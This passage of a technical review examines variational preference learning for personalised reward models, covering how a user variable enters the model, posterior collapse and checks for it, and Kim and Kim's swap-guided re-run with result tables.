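Not every reward model that takes z as an input can make use of it. Suppose the reward is r(s) + g(z), where s is a response. The predicted probability is

σ( [r(A) + g(z)] − [r(B) + g(z)] ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ),

so g cancels and every user gets the same prediction. A model of this form could represent one user being more generous than another overall, but choices between pairs contain no information about generosity. The prediction loss would send no gradient to the encoder, and the KL penalty would push every user's distribution back to the prior. To matter, z has to change how one response compares with another.

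Poddar and colleagues concatenate z with the embedding of the response, e (a vector of numbers that a language model computes from the text), and feed the result to a small neural network. The network needs at least one nonlinear layer, because a linear one computes w·e + v·z, and v·z cancels as before. One hidden layer is enough for the chatbot example. Let e be +1 for a detailed answer and −1 for a short one, and let z be +1 for a user who likes detail and −1 for one who likes brevity. Two standard hidden units can compute the reward |e + z|, which is 2 when the answer suits the user and 0 when it doesn't. The detailed answer's reward minus the short answer's is then +2 for the user who likes detail and −2 for the one who likes brevity, as required.

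Concatenation can in principle express any interaction between z and the embedding, but the network has to learn it, whereas feature-wise scaling builds one in. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses z to compute a multiplier γₖ(z) and a shift δₖ(z) for each feature eₖ of the embedding, then scores the modified embedding γₖ(z)eₖ + δₖ(z). If the final scoring layer is linear with weights wₖ, the shifts cancel in the difference between the two responses' scores, so each user has a personal weight, wₖγₖ(z), on every feature.

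Kim and Kim's tests suggest that scaling helps a model use an informative z but doesn't make z informative. On UF-P-4 with Llama-3.1-8B, where VPL was already not using z, adding only scaling changed accuracy from 57.1% to 57.0%. Adding it to a version with a more flexible posterior raised accuracy from 59.1% to 62.1%. When the model already had their third change, a loss that guides the encoder, scaling added less than 0.1 points. Scaling was more useful with noisy data. After they flipped a quarter of the labels, a smaller Llama model scored 61.4% with scaling and 58.1% without it.

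A vector can also be added without cancelling, depending on where it is added. In *Latent Preference Coding*, Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025) train the policy directly, without a separate reward model, and add z to the hidden state just before the layer that predicts the next word. Because that layer is linear, adding z raises or lowers each word's score by an amount that is the same at every position. Two responses contain different words, so the effect doesn't cancel. For example, z could favour short answers by raising the score of the end-of-text marker. But a given z can't raise a word's score in one context and lower it in another.

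### The additive term in a federated variant

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which labels stay on each client's device and a server combines the clients' model updates. Its preference model takes both responses in one prompt, marked A and B, and gives each letter a score. A small network f turns z into two numbers, which it adds to the scores for A and B.

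These numbers don't cancel, because f has a separate output for each letter. But f doesn't take the responses as input, so for a given z it shifts the log-odds of answering "A" by the same amount c for every pair. It can therefore represent only a tendency to pick the first response or the second.

Adding a constant for each user to the shared model's log-odds cannot represent two users with opposite preferences. Suppose one user always prefers response X and the other always prefers response Y, regardless of the order in which they appear. Let u be the shared model's log-odds of answering "A" when X is in that position, v its log-odds when Y is, and c₁ and c₂ the constants added for the two users. Fitting the first user requires u + c₁ > 0 and v + c₁ < 0, so u > v. Fitting the second requires u + c₂ < 0 and v + c₂ > 0, so u < v. No values of c₁ and c₂ can satisfy both. VPL is supposed to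 represent this kind of disagreement, and concatenation handles it easily.

A second problem is that the training algorithm computes z from the same labelled pair that it then predicts, using the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Those hidden states probably contain information about position, so the sign of the difference could reveal whether A or B won, and f could pass the answer on. For the smaller of their two language models, Koo and colleagues drop the shared scores at random with probability 0.5 during training, so that the prediction must depend on z alone. If the responses come in random order, a user's stable taste can't predict the winning letter without information about the responses, so only a leaked answer could bring the loss below chance on the steps where the scores are dropped.

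The reported results are nevertheless good. Half the clients had labels for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a GPT-4o judge compared the trained policy's responses with the untrained model's. With ten clients and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the full method won 66.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 89.2% on harmlessness. A plain federated version of VPL won 62.2% and 84.6%, and federated direct preference optimisation with no user variable won 48.1% and 77.3%. On clients left out of training, plain federated VPL fell to 49.3% and 75.2%, while the full method won 63.2% and 91.2%.

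The model in the equations seems unable to produce these gains by learning different tastes. The policy takes z as an input, but it learns from labels that the preference model assigns, and by the argument above those labels differ between clients only in how often they favour a position. The appendix also caps each win-rate evaluation at 30 samples. A single win rate near 60% would then have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, far more than the spread of 1 to 3 points reported with the results. The experiment would be more convincing if it showed the two responses in both orders and computed z from other pairs.

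### The language-model version

Poddar and colleagues had to give a reward model several labelled pairs without making its input very long. Eight pairs contain sixteen responses, each with its prompt, and putting all that text in front of every new response would be slow, so they compress it in stages.

A pretrained language model first processes each prompt and response together, and VPL uses the embedding at the last token (a word or part of a word) as a summary. Poddar and colleagues also tried a weighted average over tokens and a method for turning language models into text encoders, but the last token worked best. They compute these embeddings once and freeze them, so processing the context set during training takes almost no compute.

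Next, a two-layer pair encoder combines the embeddings of the two responses in each labelled pair. Its input must indicate which response the user preferred, and the order of the two embeddings can do this. A self-attention layer then processes all the encoded pairs together, so the weight it gives one label can depend on the others. The encoder outputs the mean and standard deviation of z. This design accepts context sets of different sizes. If the pairs carry no position markers, their order does not affect the output, which is appropriate because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order.

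To score a new response, VPL concatenates its embedding with a sample of z and passes both to the reward network. Training also adjusts the language model through low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by learning only a small correction to the model's weights. The context embeddings are frozen, so this can improve only how the model represents the responses it scores. The encoder still relies on the original language model's last-token embeddings. If those contain little information about honesty, for instance, the encoder will have trouble recognising a user who cares about it.

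| Setting | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard context size | 8 pairs | 8 pairs |
| Pool of context questions | 100 | 16 |
| Dimensions of z | 512 | 1,024 |
| Batch size | 32 | 512 |

For larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to show each target pair several times with different contexts. They make four or eight copies of each target and draw a new context set from the same user's pool for each copy. If a target always came with the same eight pairs, the encoder could recognise those pairs and memorise the label that goes with them. Resampling trains the model to make the same prediction from different sets of one user's labels. Even a pool of 16 questions contains 12,870 possible sets of eight, but the encoder could still memorise the individual questions.

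They contrast this with earlier work in which forcing text through a single embedding hurt performance, and credit the architecture and the resampled contexts for avoiding the problem. They don't report accuracy without resampling, so how much it contributed is unknown.

### Choosing a prior

The simplest prior is a fixed standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. It has a closed-form KL divergence and adds nothing to train. Its scale is arbitrary because no one knows in advance where different users should lie, but the encoder and reward model can adapt to it during training.

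Poddar and colleagues also tried a normal prior with a learned mean and variance, and found that it made training more stable and improved performance in their simulated control tasks. The benefit presumably comes from easier optimisation, as the prior can move towards the encoder's outputs early in training. The learned prior doesn't describe a wider range of populations, because shifting and rescaling z turns any such prior back into the standard one without changing the KL divergence, and the first layer of the reward network can undo the shift and rescaling.

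A discrete prior makes the stronger assumption that each user belongs to one of K types. The integral over z then becomes a sum of K terms, so a developer could calculate p(D) and the posterior exactly, without an encoder or a bound. UF-P-4, which simulates four types, would need only four evaluations per label. However, the developer has to choose K, and people who differ by degree fit poorly into separate types.

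Gong and colleagues use a discrete variable more flexibly, learning a codebook of vectors and forming z as a weighted average of them. Picking one code at random would block gradients, so they use Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the hard choice with smoothly varying weights. Accuracy was highest with 32 to 64 codes. With Llama3-8B and direct preference optimisation, adding the codes raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 69.3% to 70.8%.

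Their prior, however, depends on the prompt and not the user. It can learn that a question about killing a Python process calls for less caution than one about killing a person, but two people who ask the same question get the same distribution over codes. Gong and colleagues leave a personalised version to future work. *EpiPersona* (2026) chooses codes based on the user. It compresses batches of a person's feedback into vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a shared codebook of personas. An extra loss encourages the encoder to use a variety of entries, since a discrete model can also end up assigning everyone the same one.

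In the federated variant, each client's prior is a mixture of the distributions inferred for other clients, with learned weights. This helps when a client has few labels, because its estimate can be drawn towards clients who seem similar instead of towards the centre of a generic prior. Each client must send the server the mean and variance of its z, 64 numbers in all. This is much less data than the labels, but it may be sensitive because it summarises someone's preferences.

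### Results in 2024

Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with the BTL baseline and with distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues), which estimates a spread of rewards for each response. The table shows pairwise accuracy.

| Method | UF-P-2, GPT-2 | UF-P-4, GPT-2 | UF-P-2, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL baseline | 49.8% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Distributional preference learning | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
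| VPL | 74.8% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs, and the Llama figures come from one run each. VPL also scored 100% on the Pets dataset, including the dog-cat pairs.

Because of how UF-P-2 was filtered, both baselines stay near 50% on it, so VPL's gains of 25 and 29 points there show that it inferred the user's type from eight labels and used it. The comparison didn't include a simpler method with access to the same labels, so the gains don't show that VPL did this better than such a method would have.

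A separate test used only the UF-P-4 user who values honesty. With nothing to personalise, BTL scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2%, so VPL's added components did not reduce accuracy. These scores also roughly indicate how predictable one user's labels are when the user's type is known. VPL's 74.8% on UF-P-2 is close to that level. On UF-P-4, VPL closed only about a third of the gap between the BTL baseline and 77%, assuming the other three types are about as predictable as the honesty user.

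The size of the advantage also seems to depend on the training setup, since Kim and Kim found almost no gain over BTL when they re-ran VPL on both datasets with Llama 3 models.

### With the KL weight at zero

The hyperparameter table for the language experiments lists β as 0.0001 for Pets and 0.0 for both UltraFeedback datasets. The KL penalty was therefore off in every experiment in the results table above, leaving only the prediction term in the training objective.

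Some of the variational design survives this. The encoder still outputs a mean and a standard deviation, training still draws z at random, and the reward model has to predict well for nearby values of z as well as for the mean. But the objective is no longer a lower bound on log p(D). In the chatbot example, an encoder that is certain of brevity after one short choice reaches −0.127, well above the true log-likelihood of −0.858. (Koo and colleagues, who set β to 0.01, write that the objective stops being a strict bound whenever β differs from 1. In fact a value above 1 only makes the bound looser.)

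Without the penalty, the training objective doesn't favor a larger σ when the user's type is uncertain. The prediction term is an average over q, and an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the best possible q puts all its probability on the single best z. If a context set leaves the user's type unclear, the best z is one for which the reward model predicts probabilities near one half. The position of z can then reflect the uncertainty, but σ need not be larger after two labels than after eight. A developer who wants to use σ to decide whether to ask another question should first check that it shrinks as labels accumulate.

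Without the penalty, a learned prior would also receive no gradient, and a fixed prior would not influence where the encoder places users. A z drawn from the prior might then be far from any real user's z and give unpredictable rewards. This matters when training a policy on random draws from the prior, as Poddar and colleagues do in their control tasks. For those tasks, they kept the penalty and repeatedly raised β from 0 to 1 during training.

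The UltraFeedback experiments tested something close to an ordinary encoder with noise added to its output. Turning the penalty off removes one cause of posterior collapse, and resampling the contexts probably prevented much of the overfitting that the penalty would otherwise have prevented. Training the same network with σ fixed at 0 and comparing the two at several context sizes could show whether the remaining randomness helps. Poddar and colleagues don't report that comparison, so the 25-point gain on UF-P-2 supports inferring a vector from a user's labels but provides little evidence about whether the inference needs to be variational.

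## Checking that the model does not ignore the user variable

A VPL model can finish training, match an ordinary reward model's accuracy and still give every user the same rewards. This happens when the encoder returns the same distribution whatever labels it receives, and the reward model ignores z. Researchers call the failure posterior collapse, because the posterior usually falls back to the prior. They already knew it from variational autoencoders, the kind of network that inspired VPL, when Kim and Kim found it in VPL itself. (The NaN values that *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports under the same name, from VPL's encoder in two control tasks, are a numerical failure.)

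### When ignoring z is cheaper

VPL's training loss is the prediction loss plus β times the KL divergence from the prior. Suppose a model that ignores z gives a user's actual choice a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693. A model that uses z gives it 88%, for a loss of 0.127. To do this, the encoder has to move one dimension of z from the prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which costs ½(1 + 0.25 − log 0.25 − 1) = 0.82 in KL. If the training loop charges the full KL for every label, the totals are:

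| | Prediction loss | KL | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore z | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Use z | 0.127 | 0.818 | 0.945 | 0.536 |

Ignoring z is cheaper at β = 1 and using it is cheaper at β = 0.5, with the break-even point at about 0.69.

If the training loop adds the full KL for every label and β is at least 1, no posterior lets a model that uses z achieve a lower loss than the best model without it, however much users differ. This is because the average reduction in loss on a label can't exceed the information z carries about that label, which can't exceed the information z carries about the context set, which in turn can't exceed the average KL. The problem goes away if the loop adds the KL once per user, as the evidence lower bound does. With eight labels like this one, the total loss is then 1.83 if the model uses z and 5.55 if it ignores z.

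Koo and colleagues attribute collapse in federated VPL to a similar imbalance, because each client has few labels to set against the KL term. When they plotted z during training, clients who wanted helpfulness stayed mixed with clients who wanted harmlessness. Plain federated VPL still beat the single-reward methods on clients it had trained on. In a test with 20 clients, it won 56% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 47% for the better of the two single-reward methods. Either the flattened plot hid a usable difference between clients, or the gain came from something other than z.

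Their remedies include a cap on the encoder's variance, so that it can't match the prior by inflating σ. A cap can't prevent collapse by itself, because every client could still get the same mean and the same capped variance. They also add a loss that pulls clients towards separate points. The server groups clients by their average z, assigns each group a prototype vector, and penalises a client whose z is far from its group's prototype. This loss counters collapse more directly, but it depends on the first rough groupings reflecting taste.

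### A reward model that can do without z

The KL penalty is only one possible reason the model ignores z. Kim and Kim point out that the reward model sees the whole prompt and response, which may be enough to predict most labels without z. If users agree on nine pairs out of ten, z helps with only one label in ten. The average saving in the example then falls from 0.566 to 0.057, and the break-even β falls from 0.69 to 0.07.

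The order in which the two networks learn probably makes this worse. The reward model can learn what users have in common from every label, while z is close to random until the encoder has learned something. At first, the reward model predicts better if it gives z little weight, but the encoder then receives only a weak gradient. Kim and Kim describe a version of this in which noisy labels and the difficulty of compressing long texts make z unstable, and the reward model learns to ignore it. Koo and colleagues observed that z received little gradient when the base language model already strongly favored one of the two answers.

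Setting β to 0, as Poddar and colleagues did for UltraFeedback, removes the penalty but not this second cause.

### Four checks

A developer can test a trained model as follows.

1. Count the active units. Run many context sets through the encoder and record the mean of z for each. A dimension is active if its mean varies across context sets by more than a small threshold. Kim and Kim use a variance of 0.005, which is a standard deviation of about 0.07.
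2. Replace z with random noise from the prior and compute how much the log-probability of the correct labels falls. If it doesn't fall, the reward model isn't using z.
3. Swap the chosen and rejected responses in every context pair, which creates a fictitious user with the opposite preferences. If the posterior mean doesn't move, the encoder isn't reading the labels.
4. Compare accuracy with a BTL model trained on the same data, on held-out pairs that divide users.

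Zero active units is good evidence of collapse, but a high count doesn't show that z is useful. The mean of z can vary because context sets contain different questions, even if it contains no information about the people who answered them. Encoding two context sets from each user would help check for this, since an informative z should differ more between users than within one user. The threshold for counting a unit as active is also somewhat arbitrary when β is tiny, because the penalty then does little to fix the scale of z.

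In Kim and Kim's noise test, the difference in log-probability stayed negligible throughout VPL's training. The encoder's mean and log-variance carried some signal at first, then drifted to about 0, their values under the standard normal prior. The test can also give a false pass if β is so small that the encoder places users far from the prior. Random noise is then unlike any z the reward model has seen, and predictions may change for that reason alone.

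Replacing z with another user's z avoids this problem. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) infer a 32-dimensional z from a person's survey answers and use it to steer a language model. They test z by replacing it with either a population value, such as the average z, or a different respondent's z. The user-specific gains in accuracy were 11.4 percentage points on simulated food preferences and 8.7 on the World Values Survey, a survey of real people's social attitudes.

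Substituting another user's z tests whether the model's predictions depend on whose labels it has, while substituting the population value shows how much personalising improves on treating everyone alike. In the chatbot example, the correct z gives 88% accuracy and the pooled prediction gives 58%, so personalising adds 30 points. Another random user's z gives only 52%, because it is often the wrong type, so using it as the baseline would overstate the gain from personalising.

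Kim and Kim ran the swap test on Pets, a simple dataset in which two user types disagree only about dogs and cats. With Llama-3.2-3B, swapping the labels reversed the sign of the posterior mean and left the variance nearly unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither the mean nor the variance changed, which they count as collapse. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy results for the 8B model on Pets, where VPL scored 75.3% and BTL scored 60.7%. A reward model that ignores z shouldn't beat BTL by about 15 points, so the plotted run may have used different settings.

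The swap test can also pass a model that fails to tell real users apart. Suppose most context pairs contain one good response and one poor one, and all real users prefer the good one. The swapped user then prefers poor responses, which no real user does. An encoder could detect that without being able to distinguish someone who values honesty from someone who values helpfulness. The test is more convincing on pairs that divide users, where the swapped labels resemble another real person's. (Researchers can reverse the labels in a prompt in the same way to test models that read past choices directly.)

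Poddar and colleagues ran a related test in 2024 by flipping some of the context labels given to a trained model. With 25% flipped, VPL still beat the baselines, and longer context sets made it more robust. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, and VPL did no better than BTL. This is good evidence that the original model used the answers. Flipping them leaves the questions unchanged, so if the choice of questions had revealed the user type, VPL should have kept its advantage over BTL.

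### Kim and Kim's re-run of VPL

Kim and Kim presented their results at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. They trained VPL and their own method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4. They used the same context size, question pool and number of dimensions of z as the original Llama experiment. The table gives pairwise accuracy averaged over three training runs, with the share of active units in brackets.

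| Model | β | UF-P-2, VPL | UF-P-2, SPL | UF-P-4, VPL | UF-P-4, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.0% (0%) | 62.6% (73%) | 56.9% (0%) | 61.5% (77%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.3% (14%) | 62.7% (70%) | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (77%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.5% (0%) | 63.6% (92%) | 57.3% (0%) | 61.9% (94%) |
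| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.5% (91%) | 63.4% (90%) | 57.2% (0%) | 62.5% (86%) |

BTL scored 57.1% on UF-P-4 with the 3B model and 57.4% with the 8B model. VPL had no active units there at any β and did no better than BTL. SPL beat VPL by 4.5 to 5.3 points, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 12,084 evaluation samples.

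On UF-P-2, BTL scored 62.3% and 62.6%, and SPL's advantage over VPL was only 0.4 to 1.1 points. With the 8B model, raising β from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ increased VPL's share of active units from 0% to 91%, but its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, to the same level as BTL. The encoder's output varied a great deal but did not help the reward model predict users' choices, so a developer who checked only active units would have wrongly accepted this model.

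The KL penalty seems too small to explain these collapses. Even if all 1,024 dimensions had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the total KL would be about 838, and the penalty would be 0.025 at the largest β and 0.00025 at the smallest. Kim and Kim's training schedule also raises the penalty's weight gradually from zero, so the penalty was even smaller for part of the run. On UF-P-2, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest β.

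More likely, the encoder never found a signal the reward model could use. The prediction loss then pushes the encoder in no consistent direction, and even a tiny penalty can slowly pull its output to the prior. The optimiser may contribute, because AdamW, which Kim and Kim used, rescales gradients so that small but consistent ones still move the weights at a normal rate. If this is right, lowering β further won't fix the problem, and the encoder needs more help finding the signal, which is roughly what SPL provides.

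### How swap-guided preference learning works

SPL makes three changes to VPL, and the first turns the swap test into a training loss. When VPL works on Pets, the opposite user has the opposite mean and the same variance, so SPL trains the encoder to produce this pattern. For each context set, it also encodes the swapped version and adds the loss

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the opposite user, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first term is 1 if the two means are identical and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The second term, which has a weight η of 0.1, encourages the log-variances to match. Kim and Kim multiply the whole loss by 10⁻⁵.

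A cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so means of (0.001, 0) and (-0.001, 0) satisfy the loss as well as (1, 0) and (-1, 0) do. The loss trains the encoder to make its output depend on the direction of the labels, but it doesn't require the difference between the two means to be large enough for the reward model to use. SPL also doesn't train the reward model to predict the fictitious user's choices.

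The second change gives the posterior a more flexible shape. A normalising flow turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one by passing each sample through a series of invertible steps. SPL draws z₀ from the encoder's normal distribution and then applies

zₖ = mₖ(zₖ₋₁, c) + sₖ(zₖ₋₁, c) · zₖ₋₁,

where small networks compute the shift m and the scale s, and c is an extra vector from the encoder. In an inverse autoregressive flow, the shift and scale for each dimension depend only on earlier dimensions. This makes the new density easy to compute, since its logarithm is the log-density of z₀ minus the sum of the logs of the absolute scales. The result can be skewed or have several peaks, which helps when a user's labels are compatible with two very different tastes.

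An ordinary flow could undo the mirrored pattern, so Kim and Kim split c into two parts. With c′ as the vector for the opposite user, they compute

c_d = ½(c − c′) and c_s = ½(c + c′).

If one entry is 3 for the real user and −1 for the opposite user, then c_d is 2 and c_s is 1. Reversing the labels changes c_d to −2 and leaves c_s at 1. The shift network receives only c_d, and the scale network receives only c_s. Anything in c that stays the same when the labels are reversed, such as the topic of the questions, cancels out of c_d, so the shift network's input has to depend on what the user chose. This may matter more than the flexible shape.

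Kim and Kim also prove that, under shared smoothness assumptions, an upper bound on the departure from the mirrored pattern is no larger for the split flow than for an ordinary one. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller actual departure, so the experiments are better evidence.

The last change is adaptive conditioning, Kim and Kim's name for feature-wise scaling by z. The three changes together add little training compute. Training the 8B model on UF-P-4 took 23.9 GPU hours with SPL and 23.8 with VPL.

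### Which parts matter

Kim and Kim trained every combination of the three parts on UF-P-4 with the 8B model.

| Mirrored means | Split flow | Adaptive conditioning | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 57.1% | 0% |
| Yes | No | No | 57.2% | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 57.0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56.9% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | 59.1% | 11% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.1% | 94% |
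| No | Yes | Yes | 62.1% | 93% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 62.2% | 96% |

Every version without the split flow collapsed. With the flow, adding either of the other two parts was enough to reach 62.1%, and adding both gained only another 0.1 points.

With the 3B model, removing the mirrored-means loss from the full method lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, even though 79% of the units stayed active. Using the loss without the flow activated 46% of the units but raised accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%. The loss therefore adds about three points to the full method with the 3B model and almost nothing with the 8B model, so a developer can't safely drop it based on the 8B results. Its weight also needs some tuning, since accuracy was 59.7% at a tenth of the default weight and 61.2% at a hundred times the default.

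Replacing the split flow with an ordinary one, while keeping the other two parts, reduced accuracy to 60.6% with the 8B model and 59.5% with the 3B model. Adding an ordinary flow to plain VPL gave 58.7% and 58.0%, respectively. A flexible posterior alone therefore helps a little, but most of SPL's gain depends on using the swapped labels in some part of the method. More flexibility isn't always better. With the 8B model, two flow steps gave 62.2% and four gave 61.9%.

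Nobody seems to have tried the simplest version of this idea on VPL, which is to keep the normal posterior and build the mirrored pattern into the encoder. Setting the mean to half the difference between the encoder's outputs for the real and swapped labels would guarantee the pattern without an extra loss. If c_d provides most of the benefit, this change should recover much of the benefit.

### Noisy labels and short context sets

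To test robustness, Kim and Kim flipped 25% of the preference pairs in UF-P-4 and trained the 3B model on the result. SPL lost only 0.2 points compared with clean data. Without adaptive conditioning, it lost more than 3 points, although 80% of its units were still active. With the mirrored-means loss also removed, it collapsed and scored 56.9%, about the same as VPL's 57.0%.

Random flips are fairly mild noise. If each of eight context labels pointed clearly to one of two user types and a quarter of them were wrong, a majority vote (with ties broken at random) would still identify the type 93% of the time. Flipped training labels shrink the reward gaps a model learns, but with enough data they don't change which response scores higher, which is all that pairwise accuracy measures. The evaluation labels were presumably clean, because flipping a quarter of them would have reduced VPL's 57%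 to about 53.5%. Real annotators' errors follow patterns, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for harm ratings, and this experiment gives little evidence of how SPL would cope with such errors.

Shortening the context sets to two to four pairs per user did far more damage. BTL and VPL both scored 56.9% on UF-P-4, and SPL scored 58.1%. SPL's advantage shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2, or about 145 extra correct predictions out of 12,084. VPL had 31% of its units active, up from zero with longer context sets, but still did no better than BTL. Most of SPL's benefit therefore requires more than four labels per user, at least when those labels come from random questions.

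### Why BTL scores 62% here and 50% in 2024

VPL beat BTL by 25 to 29 points on UF-P-2 in 2024, but both scored 62% to 63% in Kim and Kim's re-run. BTL's score had risen from about 50%. Collapse of the user variable can't explain that rise, because BTL has no user variable, so something about the data must have changed. The re-run is therefore not a clear failure to replicate.

The 2024 score results from the filter Poddar and colleagues applied. They kept only the pairs on which the two users made opposite choices, about 4,000 in all, so BTL scores near 50% however good the language model is.

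Kim and Kim describe labelling each pair by the relevant score but mention no step that removes pairs on which the users agree. Their UF-P-2 has 55,636 training samples and 6,042 evaluation samples. These counts alone don't show whether such pairs were removed, because Poddar and colleagues made up to eight copies of each training pair with different contexts. At eight copies, 4,000 pairs labelled by each of two users would give about 64,000 samples.

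A better clue is that Kim and Kim's UF-P-4 has 111,272 training samples and 12,084 evaluation samples, exactly twice as many of each as the other dataset. We would expect this if every user type labelled the same 30,839 pairs in both datasets. Under the 2024 filters, the number of pairs per type differed between the datasets (about 4,000 and 7,500), and UF-P-4 also dropped each type's own ties, so an exact doubling would be very unlikely.

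Kim and Kim's UF-P-2 therefore probably includes many pairs on which the two users agree, though this is an inference. The cause could be a command-line option. In the code that Poddar and colleagues released, the command that builds UF-P-4 has an option that the UF-P-2 command lacks, and the instructions don't explain what the option does.

We can estimate how often users would agree in such a dataset. In 2024, BTL scored 77% when all labels came from one simulated user. If BTL also correctly predicts 77% of the pairs that users agree on here, and half of the rest, then an overall score of 62% implies that the users agree on about 44% of pairs. The other 56% could be real disagreements, or ties to which the dataset assigns an arbitrary winner.

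If all of the 30,839 remaining pairs are real disagreements, a model that knew each user's type could gain about 15 points over BTL, and SPL's one-point gain is a small part of that. But Poddar and colleagues found only about 4,000 real disagreements in the 64,000 original pairs. Depending on how many of those are in the new dataset, they would make up 6% to 13% of it, and knowing the user's type would be worth only about 2 to 4 points. SPL's gain would then be a fair share of what is possible. VPL's failure to beat BTL would also be weaker evidence against VPL, since the encoder would have had few training labels from which to learn a useful z.

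This account doesn't fully explain BTL's drop to 57%. If all four types label the same pairs in UF-P-4, the drop means that one shared ranking fits the labels for instruction following and truthfulness much less well, and it isn't obvious why. The rise from 53.5% in 2024 to 57% on UF-P-4 is easier to understand. The 2024 version already contained pairs on which three types outvoted the fourth, and a stronger language model could do better on those pairs without any change in filtering.

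β may have contributed to VPL's lower score, though it can't explain BTL's higher one. If the encoder has found no signal and β is the only consistent influence on it, even Kim and Kim's smallest value, 3 × 10⁻⁷, can matter, whereas the original value of 0 would not. The settings listed for the re-run also don't include repeating targets with fresh contexts, which Poddar and colleagues considered essential for larger datasets.

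The re-run shows that VPL can collapse under plausible settings, but not that the 2024 result was wrong. Two experiments would separate the explanations. The first is to train VPL with β = 0 and resampled contexts on Kim and Kim's data, and report accuracy only on pairs where the user types disagree. The second is to run the noise and swap tests on the datasets and model checkpoints that Poddar and colleagues released, which requires no training.

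## Estimating the variable for a new user and updating it

VPL needs no further training when a new user arrives. The user labels a few pairs, the encoder turns those labels into a distribution over z in one forward pass, and the reward model scores responses using a z sampled from that distribution. This is called amortised inference because developers do the heavy computation once, in training, and reuse the result for every later user.

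The user variable z can be set to the posterior mean or to a random sample from the posterior. Poddar and colleagues describe sampling it at test time, while Xu and colleagues sample it during training and use the mean for evaluation.

When the user labels more pairs, the developer adds them to the context set and encodes the whole set again. The encoder doesn't take its earlier output as an input, so the system has to store the labels (or the embeddings of the responses) as well as z. Re-encoding takes little compute because only the new responses have to go through the language model. Xu and colleagues re-encode the set after every answer.

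### A worked example

Suppose z is a single number, equal to the reward gap between responses A and B, with a standard normal prior. A user has chosen A all n times. The log of the posterior is then n log σ(z) − z²/2, plus a constant, and it peaks where

n(1 − σ(z)) = z.

The left side is the labels' pull on the estimate, which weakens as the model predicts the labels better, and the right side is the prior's pull, which grows as the estimate moves away from 0.

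| Labels, all for A | Most probable z | Predicted chance of A next | Standard deviation of z | Chance that a random draw of z favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.90 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74% | 0.75 | 7% |
| 16 | 1.97 | 88% | 0.61 | under 0.1% |

(The standard deviations are approximations based on the curvature at the peak.)

Without the prior, the most probable z would be infinite after a single label for A, and the model would predict A with certainty. With the prior, the model predicts A with 60% probability after that label, and later labels can raise or lower the prediction. Three labels for A raise it to 71%, and a fourth label, this time for B, lowers it to 62%.

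Using the most probable z makes little difference here, since averaging over the whole posterior gives 59%, 73% and 87%. A random draw is much worse when there are few labels. After one label, it ranks the two responses in the wrong order a third of the time, so the mean is safer for scoring.

A wider prior restrains the estimate less. With a standard deviation of 2, one label would move z to 1.04, as far as four labels do in the table. A KL weight of 0.25 has the same effect on the peak, and a weight of 0 removes the restraint. Kim and Kim say that VPL's pull towards the prior prevents overfitting to one user's labels, but Poddar and colleagues switched it off for UltraFeedback. Their encoder could still learn to restrain its estimates somewhat, because the training loss rises when z fits the context but mispredicts the same user's other choices. This learned restraint may not carry over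 to users or context sizes unlike those in training.

### More labels and noisier labels

In Poddar and colleagues' simulated kitchen, asking more questions helped mainly because it made an informative one more likely. One informative answer is enough there to identify the type of a user who answers consistently, whereas evidence accumulates gradually in the worked example. If half the possible questions are informative, the chance that a random set includes none of them is 25% for two questions, 6% for four, and 0.4% for eight.

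Results from real people also suggest that a few answers can provide much of the benefit of a person's full answer history. On the World Values Survey, Xu and colleagues recovered 43.5% of that benefit from one question and 70.1% from two, although their system selected informative questions.

VPL still beat the baselines with a quarter of its context labels flipped, and the noise hurt it less when the context set was larger. A majority vote between two user types would improve in the same way. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong and ties are broken at random, the vote picks the right type 75% of the time with two labels, 84% with four, 93% with eight and 98% with sixteen.

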